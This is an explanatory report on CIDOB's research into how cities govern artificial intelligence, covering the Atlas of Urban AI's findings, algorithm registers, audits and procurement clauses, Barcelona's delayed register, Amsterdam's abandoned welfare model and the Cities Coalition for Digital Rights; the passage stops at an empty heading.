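# CIDOB's research on how cities govern artificial intelligence and digital rights

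## CIDOB's study of AI in cities and what its Atlas found

CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, studies world politics and the place of cities in it. Since 2021 it has also studied how city governments use and regulate algorithms, such as those that steer traffic, answer residents' questions or help decide who gets a benefit. Marta Galceran-Vercher, a political scientist, leads this research. Her staff profile, CIDOB's *Marta Galceran Vercher*, lists earlier jobs at a consultancy that advised local governments and at the Smart City Expo World Congress, a Barcelona trade fair where CIDOB has since presented its work on AI.

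The research belongs to CIDOB's Global Cities Programme, which has run since 2017 under an agreement with Barcelona City Council that CIDOB has since renewed (CIDOB, 2021). A council press file on an earlier renewal, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *L’Ajuntament i el CIDOB renoven el seu conveni de col·laboració* (2020), describes a joint programme whose research agenda the two parties agree on together. In its statement of values, CIDOB calls itself independent and also commits to attending to the needs of public institutions.

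Two other bodies connect the programme to city governments. In November 2018 Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights (the Coalition). They defined digital rights, in the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *New York City, Amsterdam, and Barcelona Launch Global Coalition*, as the human rights that people have when they use the internet and digital technologies. Members commit themselves to five principles:

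- universal and equal access to the internet, and digital literacy
- privacy, data protection and security
- transparency, accountability and non-discrimination of data, content and algorithms
- participatory democracy, diversity and inclusion
- open and ethical standards for digital services

The transparency principle applies most directly to AI. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Our Principles & Declaration* states that people should have understandable information about the algorithms that affect their lives and be able to challenge unfair ones. To join the coalition, a city needs a political commitment to digital rights and evidence of policies that protect them, according to the Global Cities Hub's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*.

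Within the Coalition, Barcelona, London and Amsterdam launched the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence (the Observatory) on 30 June 2021. CIDOB leads it, with support from UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for cities. *Barcelona, London and Amsterdam create the Global Observatory of Artificial Intelligence* (Fuentealba Diez, 2021) describes the Observatory as one of the measures in Barcelona's municipal AI strategy. The Observatory's main product is the Atlas of Urban AI (the Atlas), a public database of city projects, policies and strategies. The partners presented the Observatory and the Atlas in Barcelona on 20 July 2022 (Fuentealba Diez, 2022, *The Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence is presented in Barcelona*).

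The cities that support this research are also among its subjects, and Barcelona is a funder, a partner and a case study. These ties give the Observatory a reason to look for good practice, which is also what its founders set it up to do. The ties are not hidden, and they do not make the figures wrong.

### What counts as urban AI

Galceran-Vercher and her colleague Alexandra Vidal define urban AI in *Mapping Urban Artificial Intelligence*, the first study of the Atlas, which CIDOB (2024) published in February of that year. Their definition, drawing on the *Urban AI Guide 2023* by Popelka and colleagues, is any system that uses algorithms to process data from the urban environment and has practical applications in a city's life and space. The term covers self-driving vehicles, urban robots, software agents and "city brains", which are platforms that run several city functions from pooled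 data.

They name three features that set urban AI apart from other AI. First, cities are complex, with many sectors that depend on one another and companies, residents' groups and public bodies that all have a stake. Second, local governments make decisions that affect millions of people, so the algorithms they use have political weight. Third, urban AI needs physical infrastructure.

A traffic camera system fits all of this easily. Austin, Texas, uses street cameras to improve traffic flow and road safety. Software interprets data from the street, and the results affect how people move through it. Drivers, pedestrians, the police and the equipment supplier all have an interest in how the system works. The city is politically accountable for the system, which depends on cameras and junctions.

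City chatbots are harder to classify as urban AI. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal include them, with Helsinki's health chatbot and the Tokyo government's use of ChatGPT among their examples. But a general language model learns mostly from text unrelated to any particular city, and the only local data may be some municipal web pages and residents' questions. Chatbots need servers, as all AI systems do, but the servers may be in another country. A chatbot is urban chiefly because a city government runs it and is responsible for what it tells people.

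In practice, then, the political feature largely determines which systems the Atlas includes, because a city government must take part in a system or support it, directly or indirectly. A delivery robot that a private firm runs on the pavement without any municipal role would meet the definition but be left out, so the Atlas is closer to a record of AI in city government than of all AI in cities.

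### How the researchers built the Atlas

The Atlas launched with 106 initiatives in 36 cities (Wray, 2022, *Atlas maps how cities around the world are using AI*), and by February 2024 it held over 200 from 70 cities. To be included, an initiative had to align explicitly with the Observatory's ethical principles, have some involvement or support from the city government, apply AI in an identifiable urban context, and have documented planning, development or use.

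Under the Observatory's six principles, a city's AI should be transparent and open, protect privacy, treat people fairly and without discrimination, be safe and secure against cyberattack, have someone accountable for it, and be sustainable. At the launch, an entry needed provisions for at least one principle, according to Wray. The February 2024 shares add up to 238%, so the average entry upheld between two and three.

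The researchers relied mostly on desk research, using city reports, government websites, technology companies' reports and the smart-city press, and added some interviews and surveys. Few officials replied, and those who were willing often struggled to get information out of their own administrations. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal acknowledge that where a city said little about a project's ethics, they could not judge it and left the project out, so they may have missed good examples.

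### What the February 2024 study found

About 80% of the initiatives were in Europe and North America. Asia had 10%, Latin America and the Caribbean 8%, and the Middle East and North Africa 1%. Governance and urban services, a broad category that includes chatbots, internal administration and waste collection, accounted for 66% of initiatives. Mobility accounted for 24%, social services and the environment for 22% each, and economic projects for only 4%. These shares overlap because an initiative could belong to several fields.

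The ethical principles were spread just as unevenly:

| Principle | Share of initiatives | Typical ways of applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and openness | 67% | Telling the public when, how and why the city uses AI; open data and open-source code |
| Privacy protection | 50% | Anonymising number plates and faces; using synthetic data |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 42% | External audits; human review of decisions |
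| Safety and cybersecurity | 40% | External audits; human review of decisions |
| Accountability | 33% | External audits; software that supports a decision without taking it |
| Sustainability | 6% | Mostly a mention in a strategy |

Galceran-Vercher and Vidal suggest that transparency leads because cities find it easy to apply. A notice or a public list of algorithms costs much less than an outside audit, which suppliers often resist on copyright grounds. This explanation is plausible, but the method of collection also favours transparency, because researchers who work from public documents will mostly find projects that cities have chosen to publicise. The 67% therefore probably overstates how open cities are about their algorithms in general.

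Transparency was especially common in social services, where an algorithm may help allocate support to people who badly need it. Mobility projects had fewer safeguards, and these mainly concerned transparency and privacy.

Of all the initiatives, 82% were projects, 12% policies and 6% strategies. The authors read this as an "acute mismatch" between the spread of algorithms and the rules for them. These proportions are weak evidence of a mismatch, since one policy can govern many projects and a city needs only one strategy. The authors' count by city is better evidence. Only 11% of the 70 cities (about eight) had an AI strategy or action plan, and 21% (about 15) had specific policies, such as contract clauses for suppliers or an advisory council. The two groups may overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

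### How far the figures reach

Europe and North America's 80% share of the Atlas reflects the Observatory's contacts as much as the actual distribution of urban AI. Cities in these regions have more money and often more legal power to run such projects, but they also publicise them more. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal acknowledge both points, as well as language barriers and their easier contact with cities already in their networks. *The Global Observatory of Urban AI launches its ATLAS* (2022), published by the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, confirms that many of the first entries came from Coalition members.

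The Atlas differs most from actual practice in security. Security projects make up 9% of its entries, although CIDOB calls security a high priority for cities. CIDOB deliberately excluded contested uses of facial recognition, a technology it says many cities use extensively. The remaining entries are uncontroversial, such as early fire detection in Hong Kong or a map of where people in Stockholm feel safe. The Atlas therefore understates cities' interest in surveillance.

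The same selection makes the finding about governance stronger. Cities are in the Atlas because they have at least one initiative with a documented ethical side, and many belong to a network that requires digital rights policies of its members. Only about one in nine of them had a strategy, so the share among all cities that use AI was very likely lower still. However, the researchers could have missed documents that a city did not publish or translate, which would make the gap look wider than it was. A city without its own AI policy may also still be bound by national or European law. Even so, this is the study's result least weakened by how the researchers chose their cases. It reflects poorly on the cities that support the Observatory as a group, though three of the five singled out as pioneers with a strategy are Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York, the Coalition's founders.

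According to the study, 66% of the initiatives were "fully implemented", 17% were being implemented and 17% were being planned, from which the authors infer that many cities have moved beyond pilots. A footnote adds that no information was available on the status or starting year of 28% of the initiatives. The three shares add up to 100%, so they appear to exclude that 28%. If so, only about 48% of all the initiatives in the Atlas (two thirds of the remaining 72%) were known to be fully implemented, and the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 76%, depending on the status of the excluded initiatives.

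The share of entries being implemented or already in full use also made an odd jump. It was about a third in July 2022, as Wray reported from Galceran-Vercher's presentation. By February 2024 it was roughly 60% of all entries, or 83% of those with a known status. The published figures do not show whether cities moved quickly, the hundred or so new entries were more mature than the old ones, or the researchers changed how they classified projects.

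Two of the study's broader claims go further than its data. The first is that urban AI has grown exponentially. The main evidence is that 64% of the cases began between 2017 and 2023, but a database begun in 2021 would favour recent projects anyway, because a chatbot that a city switched off in 2014 probably no longer has a web page. The second claim is that AI is not confined to large cities, since 66% of the cities in the Atlas have between 250,000 and 1 million residents. But the world has more cities of that size than cities of over a million, so they could make up most of the list and still be less likely to use AI. The Atlas does establish the narrower point that some mid-sized cities use AI, which is useful for officials who assume they cannot.

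The latest published count also appears to date from February 2024. CIDOB presented the study as a "first edition" at a trade fair event, CIDOB's *Global AI Regulation*, but the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights lists no second Atlas report in its news up to December 2025. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, still marked the database as active in April 2026, but its listing, *Atlas of Urban AI* (2024), gives no number of entries. CIDOB's later work has built on the 2024 findings instead of updating them. In a monograph on how cities put ethics into practice, *Ethical urban AI in practice* by Álvarez, Galceran-Vercher and colleagues regrouped the six principles into four, merging accountability with transparency and dropping safety as a separate heading.

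After that count, in March 2026, Barcelona replaced its 2021 AI strategy, partly because of generative AI. The new strategy, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), also includes plans to widen the Observatory's aims and turn it into a forum on responsible digital change in cities. Experts and representatives of the AI "ecosystem", which the council defines as including companies that supply AI systems, would take part in its analysis. If the plan goes ahead, suppliers could contribute to research that already relies on their customers.

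### Why sustainability came last

The 6% for sustainability is lower than the 22% of initiatives that deal with the environment and resources because the Observatory's principle mostly concerns limiting the environmental impact of AI itself. Cities were using AI for environmental ends, but they rarely limited that impact.

In *The AI Environmental Footprint*, CIDOB's latest account of the subject, Frois (2025) builds on this distinction, which she takes from a 2021 article by van Wynsberghe. "AI for sustainability" means using algorithms to reach ecological or social goals, while "sustainable AI" means limiting the energy and materials the technology uses and the waste it produces over its whole life. One example of AI for sustainability is a project in Barcelona that is developing an AI-based map of the neighbourhoods most exposed to climate risks, so that the city can direct investment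 to them. To call the map sustainable AI as well, the city would have to know how much electricity the system uses, where the hardware comes from and what happens to it after use, and act on that information.

Frois writes that most municipal strategies favour AI for sustainability, but few cities build measures of environmental impact into the systems they adopt. Part of the reason is that the data centres a city's software depends on are often far away, so the city can get smoother traffic while another region supplies the power and cooling. Patrick Maurelli, an energy researcher at Sapienza University in Rome, said the benefit is in Barcelona, "the damage in Ireland, and the profit in California".

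Buying AI from suppliers probably adds to the problem. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal point out that most cities do so because they lack the money and skills to develop it themselves. A city that rents AI software may never see how much electricity the software uses. That would also lower the count in the Atlas, since the researchers could include only what someone had documented. Where sustainability did appear, it was mainly as a stated aim in a strategy and seldom as a feature of a working project.

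Frois's briefing updates the argument to December 2025 but contains no new measurements. It summarises a panel of four specialists at the Smart City Expo in November. CIDOB organised the panel with Barcelona City Council and the Coalition, and the European Commission co-funded it. Frois bases her account of city practice on the 2024 Atlas study and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), a chapter in CIDOB's own monograph *Sustainability in Urban AI*. She also reports that data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity and that their demand is expected to more than double by 2030. The 1.5% figure covers data centres of every kind, so it doesn't show how much electricity a city's chatbot or traffic model uses.

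Without such figures, a city can still ask whether it needs AI for a task. "Frugal AI", the approach in France's national strategy, starts with this question. As a French environment ministry official described it to the panel, the approach means using AI only where necessary, keeping the energy use of software and hardware low, and applying AI in areas that respect the planet's ecological limits. France has also introduced a national standard for measuring AI's ecological footprint, which cities could ask suppliers to apply.

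In its 2026 strategy, the Ajuntament de Barcelona notes how much energy, money and labour it takes to design, train and run AI systems. In response, it aims to reuse AI systems and promote "green algorithms" within the council. It plans a register of systems that other public bodies can adopt instead of commissioning their own. Reuse saves on design and training, but every city that adopts a system still needs electricity to run it.

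## How cities govern their own algorithms

In CIDOB's December 2024 monograph, Álvarez and colleagues collected the instruments that cities use to turn principles such as fairness into procedures, which they call policy mechanisms. A principle alone gives little help to an official who has to buy software for sorting benefit applications. The official needs to know which groups of applicants to compare, how big a difference in error rates is acceptable, who can halt the project and what to tell a person whose application the software has flagged.

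*Conclusions. Policy mechanisms, challenges and recommendations in urban AI* (Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D’oleo, 2024) sorts policy mechanisms for urban AI into 14 categories by main function. The table below groups the categories by broader purpose.

| Purpose | CIDOB's categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Guide officials | Principles, strategies and guidelines | AI strategy, internal protocol |
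| Restrict use | Local regulations and laws | Ban on a contested application |
| Inform the public | Transparency and explainability mechanisms | Algorithm register |
| Assess systems | Algorithmic impact assessment; audits and regulatory inspection | Bias analysis, annual audit |
| Oversee decisions and allow appeal | Human oversight, accountability, hearing and appeal procedures; advisory and oversight bodies | Objection procedure, expert council |
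| Control purchasing | Procurement conditions | Contract clauses |
| Build capacity | Alliances and learning groups; capacity-building; local innovation and experimentation; community engagement | Staff training, public consultation |
| Manage data and other matters | Data governance; other policies and measures | Open data portal, tax credits |

The categories differ greatly in force, from strategies, which are non-binding guidance, to contract clauses, which bind suppliers. Some also overlap, since an ethics board counts as community engagement and an advisory board as oversight. AI observatories count as a policy mechanism too, so in its comparison of cities CIDOB credits Barcelona for the Observatory that CIDOB itself runs.

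### Assessments, audits and contract clauses

An algorithmic impact assessment evaluates the risks and harms a system might cause. A public body carries it out before or during deployment, and the procedure builds on older ones such as environmental and data protection impact assessments. An audit examines how a particular system works and measures it against standards set in advance, usually during or after the system's introduction.

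Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo distinguish three kinds of audit by who carries them out and what they can see. In a first-party audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. A second-party auditor comes from outside and can examine both the system's inner workings and its results. A third-party auditor sees only the results. More independent auditors can therefore have less information, and may find that a system treats two groups differently without being able to find out why.

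A procurement clause is a condition that a city writes into a tender or contract, such as a requirement that the supplier disclose how it tested for discrimination. *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* separates two kinds of information a government may need from a supplier. Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, its data and how the supplier developed it, including any steps against bias. Explainability means the government can tell a person how the algorithm reached a result that affects them, in enough detail for them to object.

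San José in California combines several of these tools in one purchasing procedure, which Vidal D'oleo describes in a case study for the monograph. A department first files a request, and the city's Digital Privacy Office analyses the risk. If the office rates the system medium-high risk, the city carries out an impact assessment and the supplier completes a factsheet and a questionnaire. After a final review, the city writes rules for the system's data, trains the users and lists the system in a public inventory. The department must report on the system's use every year, and residents can comment on the reports. Assessing the risk early matters because a city can demand much more from a supplier before it signs a contract than afterwards.

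### Algorithm registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city algorithm registers in September 2020 (Wray, 2023, *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*). Helsinki describes its register as "a window into the artificial intelligence systems" it uses (Eurocities, *How does your city use and manage your digital data*). Amsterdam's stated aim resembles the Coalition's transparency principle but adds that the information should be current.

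Seven more cities (Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia) then worked through Eurocities, a network of European cities, to turn these two registers into a common model. Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents the result, a free, open-source "data schema", which is a fixed set of fields for describing an algorithm. CIDOB's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* points out that if every city fills in the same fields, people can compare algorithms within a city and between cities.

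Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) defines a register as a standardised, searchable and archivable way to document decisions and assumptions, from a system's development until the city dismantles it. With such a record, a new official could find out why a predecessor accepted a certain error rate, and a journalist could check whether the city had changed a system's purpose.

The fields cover matters such as the training data, the legal basis and human supervision. Some public bodies go further. The AOC, a consortium that helps Catalan public bodies with digital administration, revised its template for algorithm transparency reports in October 2026. Its reports set out:

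- the problem the system should solve, and the groups it may affect
- the data, the way the system works and its limitations
- the role of human staff
- the system's legal classification and the duties that follow from it
- the management of risks

The city writes the entries itself, but for a purchased system it depends on what the supplier is willing or obliged to disclose. A good register therefore requires procurement clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose this information. Each entry is also the city's own account of its system, unless an auditor has checked it. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a review of these instruments, also covers repositories published by universities, civil society groups and private organisations.

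One of the first entries in Amsterdam's register describes the city's automated parking control. Cars with cameras drive through the city, and software reads the number plates of parked vehicles. The system then checks each plate against a national parking database to see whether the driver has paid or holds a permit. If it finds neither, a parking inspector looks at the images for an innocent explanation, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The entry also has sections on the data, non-discrimination, human oversight and risks.

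A driver who has been fined can learn from this entry that an inspector was supposed to look at the photographs, but needs the file on that fine to find out what the inspector saw. A city can have an excellent register without giving reasons to the people its systems affect. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo make the same distinction between public transparency, which means informing everyone about a system, and a right to explanation, which entitles a person to reasons for a specific decision about them.

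### Six cities compared

The monograph includes case studies of Barcelona, Amsterdam, New York, San José, Dubai and Singapore. All six have a strategy or similar document, a set of AI principles, a website with information on AI and an open data portal. They differ more in the mechanisms that constrain a city or its suppliers:

| Mechanism | Barcelona | Amsterdam | New York | San José | Dubai | Singapore |
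|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procurement clauses | Planned | Yes | Planned | Yes | No | No |
| Public algorithm register | Planned | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Audits | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Procedure for feedback or objections | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

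According to CIDOB's summary, three cities have a public register, but Barcelona's is described in its case study as planned and not fully implemented, which leaves two working registers. New York had set up a directory of purchased AI tools, but only for its own staff.

Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo caution that six cities are a small sample. They also had little time, and most of their evidence comes from the United States and Europe. A "No" in the table means only that they recorded no such mechanism. But they picked cities that had made an effort to govern AI, so if registers or audits are rare among these, they are unlikely to be common elsewhere.

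Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo report that experts and civil servants regard audits as one of the most important safeguards, yet few cities use them. They attribute this to resistance from suppliers, which they had already noted in the Atlas study, and to a lack of technical staff in city governments. Amsterdam, which conducts annual audits, fits this explanation. Its standard contract clauses oblige suppliers to provide information, and it is the only one of the six cities with a dedicated municipal AI team. The audits are first-party because ACAM, the city's own audit service, carries them out.

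The authors also list wider challenges. Cities struggle to recruit specialists, and most guidance on ethical AI ignores the circumstances of local government. Officials fear a public backlash when they disclose an AI system, and other departments tend to leave AI to the IT department. Urban data are often poor, partly because administrations do not share them well. Discrimination by an algorithm is harder to detect than discrimination by a person and can affect many more people at once, so the usual legal remedies work less well.

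The authors recommend that cities adapt general principles to local priorities, train staff and join networks that share knowledge. Each AI project should have a named lead, several channels for feedback and a budget for explaining the system to staff and the public. They also favour open-source code, better data management, diverse project teams and controlled trials of new systems.

Most of the recommendations are sensible, but much of what they propose requires staff and money that, as the authors have just described, cities lack. Naming a project lead is an exception, as it costs almost nothing and gives residents someone to hold responsible. The recommendations are weakest on audits. The authors identify suppliers as an obstacle, but they do not recommend that cities insist on a right to audit when they sign a contract, which is when cities have the most bargaining power.

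### Barcelona's unfinished register

Barcelona shows how long it can take a city to put its promises into practice. In its April 2021 strategy, the city promised to create a public register of all the algorithms it uses that affect people and to include clauses in its tenders that protect people's rights, according to Barcelona City Council's website. The strategy also favoured AI that makes recommendations over AI that takes decisions.

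In December 2022 Barcelona's city council adopted a protocol for introducing algorithmic systems, covering every stage from tender to dismantling. Its risk levels are taken from the EU AI Act, which was then a draft. CIDOB's *Barcelona approves an internal protocol to introduce AI into municipal services* explains that the city must reject systems with unacceptable risk and commission an impact study for those with high risk.

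Accounts differ on who carries out that study. According to CIDOB's article, an external consultant does it. According to the monograph's case study, a commission of municipal managers does the assessment, though impact studies are also among the tasks of the city's advisory council of 15 independent experts. The difference matters because managers who want a system to go ahead have a reason to judge it leniently.

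The register took longer. In January 2023, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023) announced that the common model would start operating that year. In December 2024, CIDOB still listed the register and the tender clauses as planned measures. In March 2025, the mayor, Jaume Collboni, promised a new AI strategy before the summer, according to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Barcelona advances in the development of a municipal Artificial Intelligence strategy* (2025). The council published the strategy a year later.

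In that strategy, Barcelona City Council lists its work on the common standard among its achievements of 2021 to 2023, but does not list a register of its own. It now plans to update the register's design and publish the contents on its transparency portal. This wording suggests that residents could not yet consult a working register in March 2026, five years after the council had promised one. The council still has to adopt the standard tender clauses and adapt the protocol to the final EU AI Act.

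Meanwhile, the city has been using the kinds of systems that a register is meant to cover. In social services, an algorithm trained on 200,000 interviews identifies a person's problems and suggests forms of support. Another system sorts residents' complaints and, by the council's figures, now classifies more than 85% of them correctly.

If the city carries out its plans, the safeguards will become considerably stronger. The advisory council would evaluate high-risk systems before and after the city introduces them. Interdisciplinary teams would audit systems periodically, and the city would publish the results. The city would also supplement its standard clauses with others for contractors that use AI in work that is not about AI, such as a consultancy that drafts a report with a chatbot. The city has budgeted €9.4 million for the whole strategy from 2026 to 2028, but that has to cover 37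 actions, and the published budget gives no separate sum for the register or the audits.

The regional government has moved faster than Barcelona and published its own register of AI systems, described in AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*. The register prioritizes systems that directly affect people and their fundamental rights, but it also includes simpler algorithms that follow fixed rules if they significantly influence official decisions. The region is subject to the same Spanish and European law as the city, so legal obstacles alone can hardly explain Barcelona's delay.

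### Do registers make cities accountable?

The case for registers is that they let residents question systems they would otherwise not have heard of, and give journalists, councillors and researchers a place to start. Filling in an entry also forces a department to find out what it has bought. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the newly launched Amsterdam and Helsinki registers as an example others could learn from.

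Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), agreeing that the registers were instructive but drawing a much less hopeful lesson from them. The registers covered only a limited number of systems, and Cath and Jansen objected to treating AI as a normal public service when automated systems had already done serious harm in welfare administration. They argued that a tidy public description takes a system out of its political context and encourages "ethics theater", a display of responsibility that does not change how power is used.

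Cities could meet the first objection by making registration compulsory, starting with the systems that pose the greatest risk to people's rights. The second is harder to answer, because a register has no field for whether the city should be looking for fraud among benefit claimants at all, and officials have often settled that question before a system is registered.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted a model that was fairer than its caseworkers and led to fewer needless investigations. Its developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, left out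 characteristics such as nationality and gender, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

In tests, the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference shrank. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also performed no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned the project.

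In one sense the safeguards worked, because the city tested the model, found it inadequate and stopped. But a register would not have revealed the problem. An entry written just before the pilot could have accurately described the purpose, the data and the correction for bias, giving readers good reason to think the model was fair. The decisive evidence came from a trial on real cases, and the city government was prepared to act on it. The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had opposed the project from the start, arguing that it treated claimants as suspects, an objection that lower error rates would not have addressed.

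A city can also require audits. New York did so for private employers with Local Law 144, which Álvarez and colleagues cite as an example of responsible policy. The law, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

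In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance with the law by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. A public register of hiring tools would at least have shown who needed an audit.

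Enforcement did little to clear this up. The city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but in two years it had received only two about hiring tools. A candidate whose employer gives no notice may never learn that software was involved.

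## How cities try to influence other governments and technology companies

A city can make rules for its own departments and, within limits, for companies in its territory. Some cities also want to influence what national governments, the EU and technology companies do elsewhere. They set an example, act together through networks and, more recently, send envoys to the companies.

### The argument for cities' normative power

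Galceran-Vercher (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cities*, makes CIDOB's main case that cities can shape the rules for AI. She credits them with "normative power", drawing on the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who define a norm as a shared expectation about appropriate behaviour. A city has this power if others come to see its way of handling AI as the proper one, even though no law requires them to follow it.

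Her argument has five steps:

1. The world's rules for AI are fragmented. The United States leaves much to companies, China relies on state control, the EU favours comprehensive law based on rights, and no global framework unites them.
2. National governments act slowly and leave gaps in the law.
3. Most experiments with AI take place in cities, where people also notice its effects most.
4. Cities can set standards of their own and spread them through networks such as the Coalition and Eurocities.
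5. AI governance can therefore partly be defined from below.

Fragmented rules leave room for cities, but also for companies, states and international organisations, most of which have more money and staff, so the fragmentation helps cities less than it seems to. In *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial* ("The other geopolitics of AI"), Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher (2024) write of "geopolitics" in the plural because the usual focus on the United States, China and the EU as competing powers hides other places and people, such as the workers in poorer countries who label data for training algorithms.

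Whether cities act on AI before national governments depends on the country. In early 2023 the United States had no federal AI law, and cities including San Francisco, Boston and Portland had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. But China had regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year of Barcelona's first AI strategy. Barcelona then took the risk levels for its protocol from the draft Act, so in that case the EU influenced the city. Cities can also be slow, as Barcelona's long-delayed register shows.

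Galceran-Vercher gives no figures for the third step. The Atlas shows that many cities use AI, but not that most experiments happen in cities, and companies develop nearly all the leading models. Cities do learn things that a ministry may not know. Amsterdam, for example, found out how its welfare model treated real applicants only by trying it on them. Such experience gives other governments and companies a reason to listen to cities, but doesn't oblige them to.

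The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. Galceran-Vercher's examples of city standards include binding rules, such as the facial recognition bans and New York's law on hiring software. These rules work within the city even if no one else's expectations change. Registers and ethical principles are better tests of normative power, because they can spread only if others choose to copy them.

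### How far city standards have spread

Algorithm registers best support the argument that cities can influence each other without compulsion. Interest in the registers, which no city was forced to adopt, grew from two cities to nine within three years. Barcelona, Amsterdam and Helsinki also hoped to link theirs so that one city could reuse another's algorithms, according to Cities Today.

However, the nine cities shared a format for describing algorithms, which is easier than running a register. All nine are European, and they cooperated through an existing network. This copying shows that like-minded cities learn from one another, but not that they influence states or companies. Evidence of that influence might be a ministry adopting the format because cities used it, or a supplier starting to disclose to all its customers the information Amsterdam had demanded.

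The European Commission uses Decidim, Barcelona's open-source software for public participation, according to Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona is the first city in the world*. This is a clearer case of Barcelona's influence beyond other cities, but it does not concern AI rules, and a rule about AI would restrict an institution more than adopting free software does.

Migration policy offers stronger evidence that cities can change what states expect. In a chapter of Martinez and Galceran-Vercher's *City Diplomacy in a Fragmented World* (2025), a CIDOB monograph, University of Melbourne researcher Daniel Pejic writes that no major UN agreement on migration directly mentioned cities before 2016. Since then, 29 sections of such agreements have done so, and all but one treat cities as actors with a part to play. City networks had campaigned for this recognition. Pejic cautions that states still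 lead these negotiations and that cities' influence is sometimes only symbolic. Even so, the texts that states agreed did change, and Galceran-Vercher's 2023 paper reports no similar change for AI.

Her paper also includes evidence against applying its argument broadly. About 90% of the Coalition's members were in Europe or the United States, and she calls cities' regulatory work on AI "essentially a Global North phenomenon". She leaves open whether their approach could inspire others in countries where the state uses technology for control. The Coalition admits only cities that have already committed to digital rights, so agreement among its members is weak evidence that they can persuade anyone else. Signing up is not strong proof of conviction either, since UN-Habitat listed Moscow among the Coalition's endorsing cities when it had 45.

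New York shows how easily a city can drop a norm. The city, a founding member of the Coalition, published an AI strategy in October 2021 that took digital rights into account. A year later, under a new administration, its technology office issued a strategic plan that did not mention AI governance or regulation. The omission surprised Galceran-Vercher. It was temporary, since CIDOB's 2024 comparison lists New York as having AI principles and a strategy or similar document. The hiring law survived the change of administration because a new team can leave a commitment out of a plan much more easily than it can repeal a law.

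### The Coalition since 2023

The Coalition has grown, but far more slowly than its founders hoped. *Twenty-six cities sign up to protect digital rights* (Andrews, 2019) reported that it had 26 members in April 2019 and wanted to reach up to 100 within 100 days. It had about 50 in early 2023 and more than 60 in June 2026, according to a council decision by Bordeaux Métropole (2026), the joint authority for Bordeaux and its suburbs. The decision names 18 members as examples. Three of them (Assaí, Maceió and Niterói) are in Brazil and the other 15 are in Europe or North America, but these examples cannot show whether the 90% share has changed.

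For most of its history the Coalition had no legal personality, so it could not sign agreements or raise or spend money. In 2025 the members asked Bordeaux Métropole to set up a non-profit association under French law. It accepted in June 2026 and agreed to contribute €7,000 for the year. The association's official address is in Bordeaux, but it will work entirely online. Whether it can hire permanent staff depends on how much members pay. If 60 cities each paid as much as Bordeaux, the annual budget would be €420,000, enough for a small office.

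The recent work of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights consists mainly of events and public statements. At the Smart City Expo in November 2025, it helped organise sessions on digital rights in cities' daily work and on disinformation (*The Coalition drives digital rights reflection*, 2025). The same month it issued a statement on a European Parliament vote about children's safety online. In May 2026 it addressed the European Democracy Shield, an EU initiative against disinformation and foreign interference. In *Cities at the Front Line of Democracy*, it asks the EU to let cities help design the initiative and to fund cooperation between them directly. Its next International Digital Rights Days are on 10 and 11 December 2026.

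The Coalition is clearly active, but much of its work concerns disinformation and online safety, and only part of it concerns how governments use algorithms. In its accounts of these events, the Coalition describes demands and discussions but mentions no decision that a government or company changed in response. CIDOB both studies cities' influence and tries to increase it. With Barcelona City Council's support, it jointly coordinates Local Europe, a project that aims to give cities a stronger voice in EU decisions.

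### Rival blocs and private money

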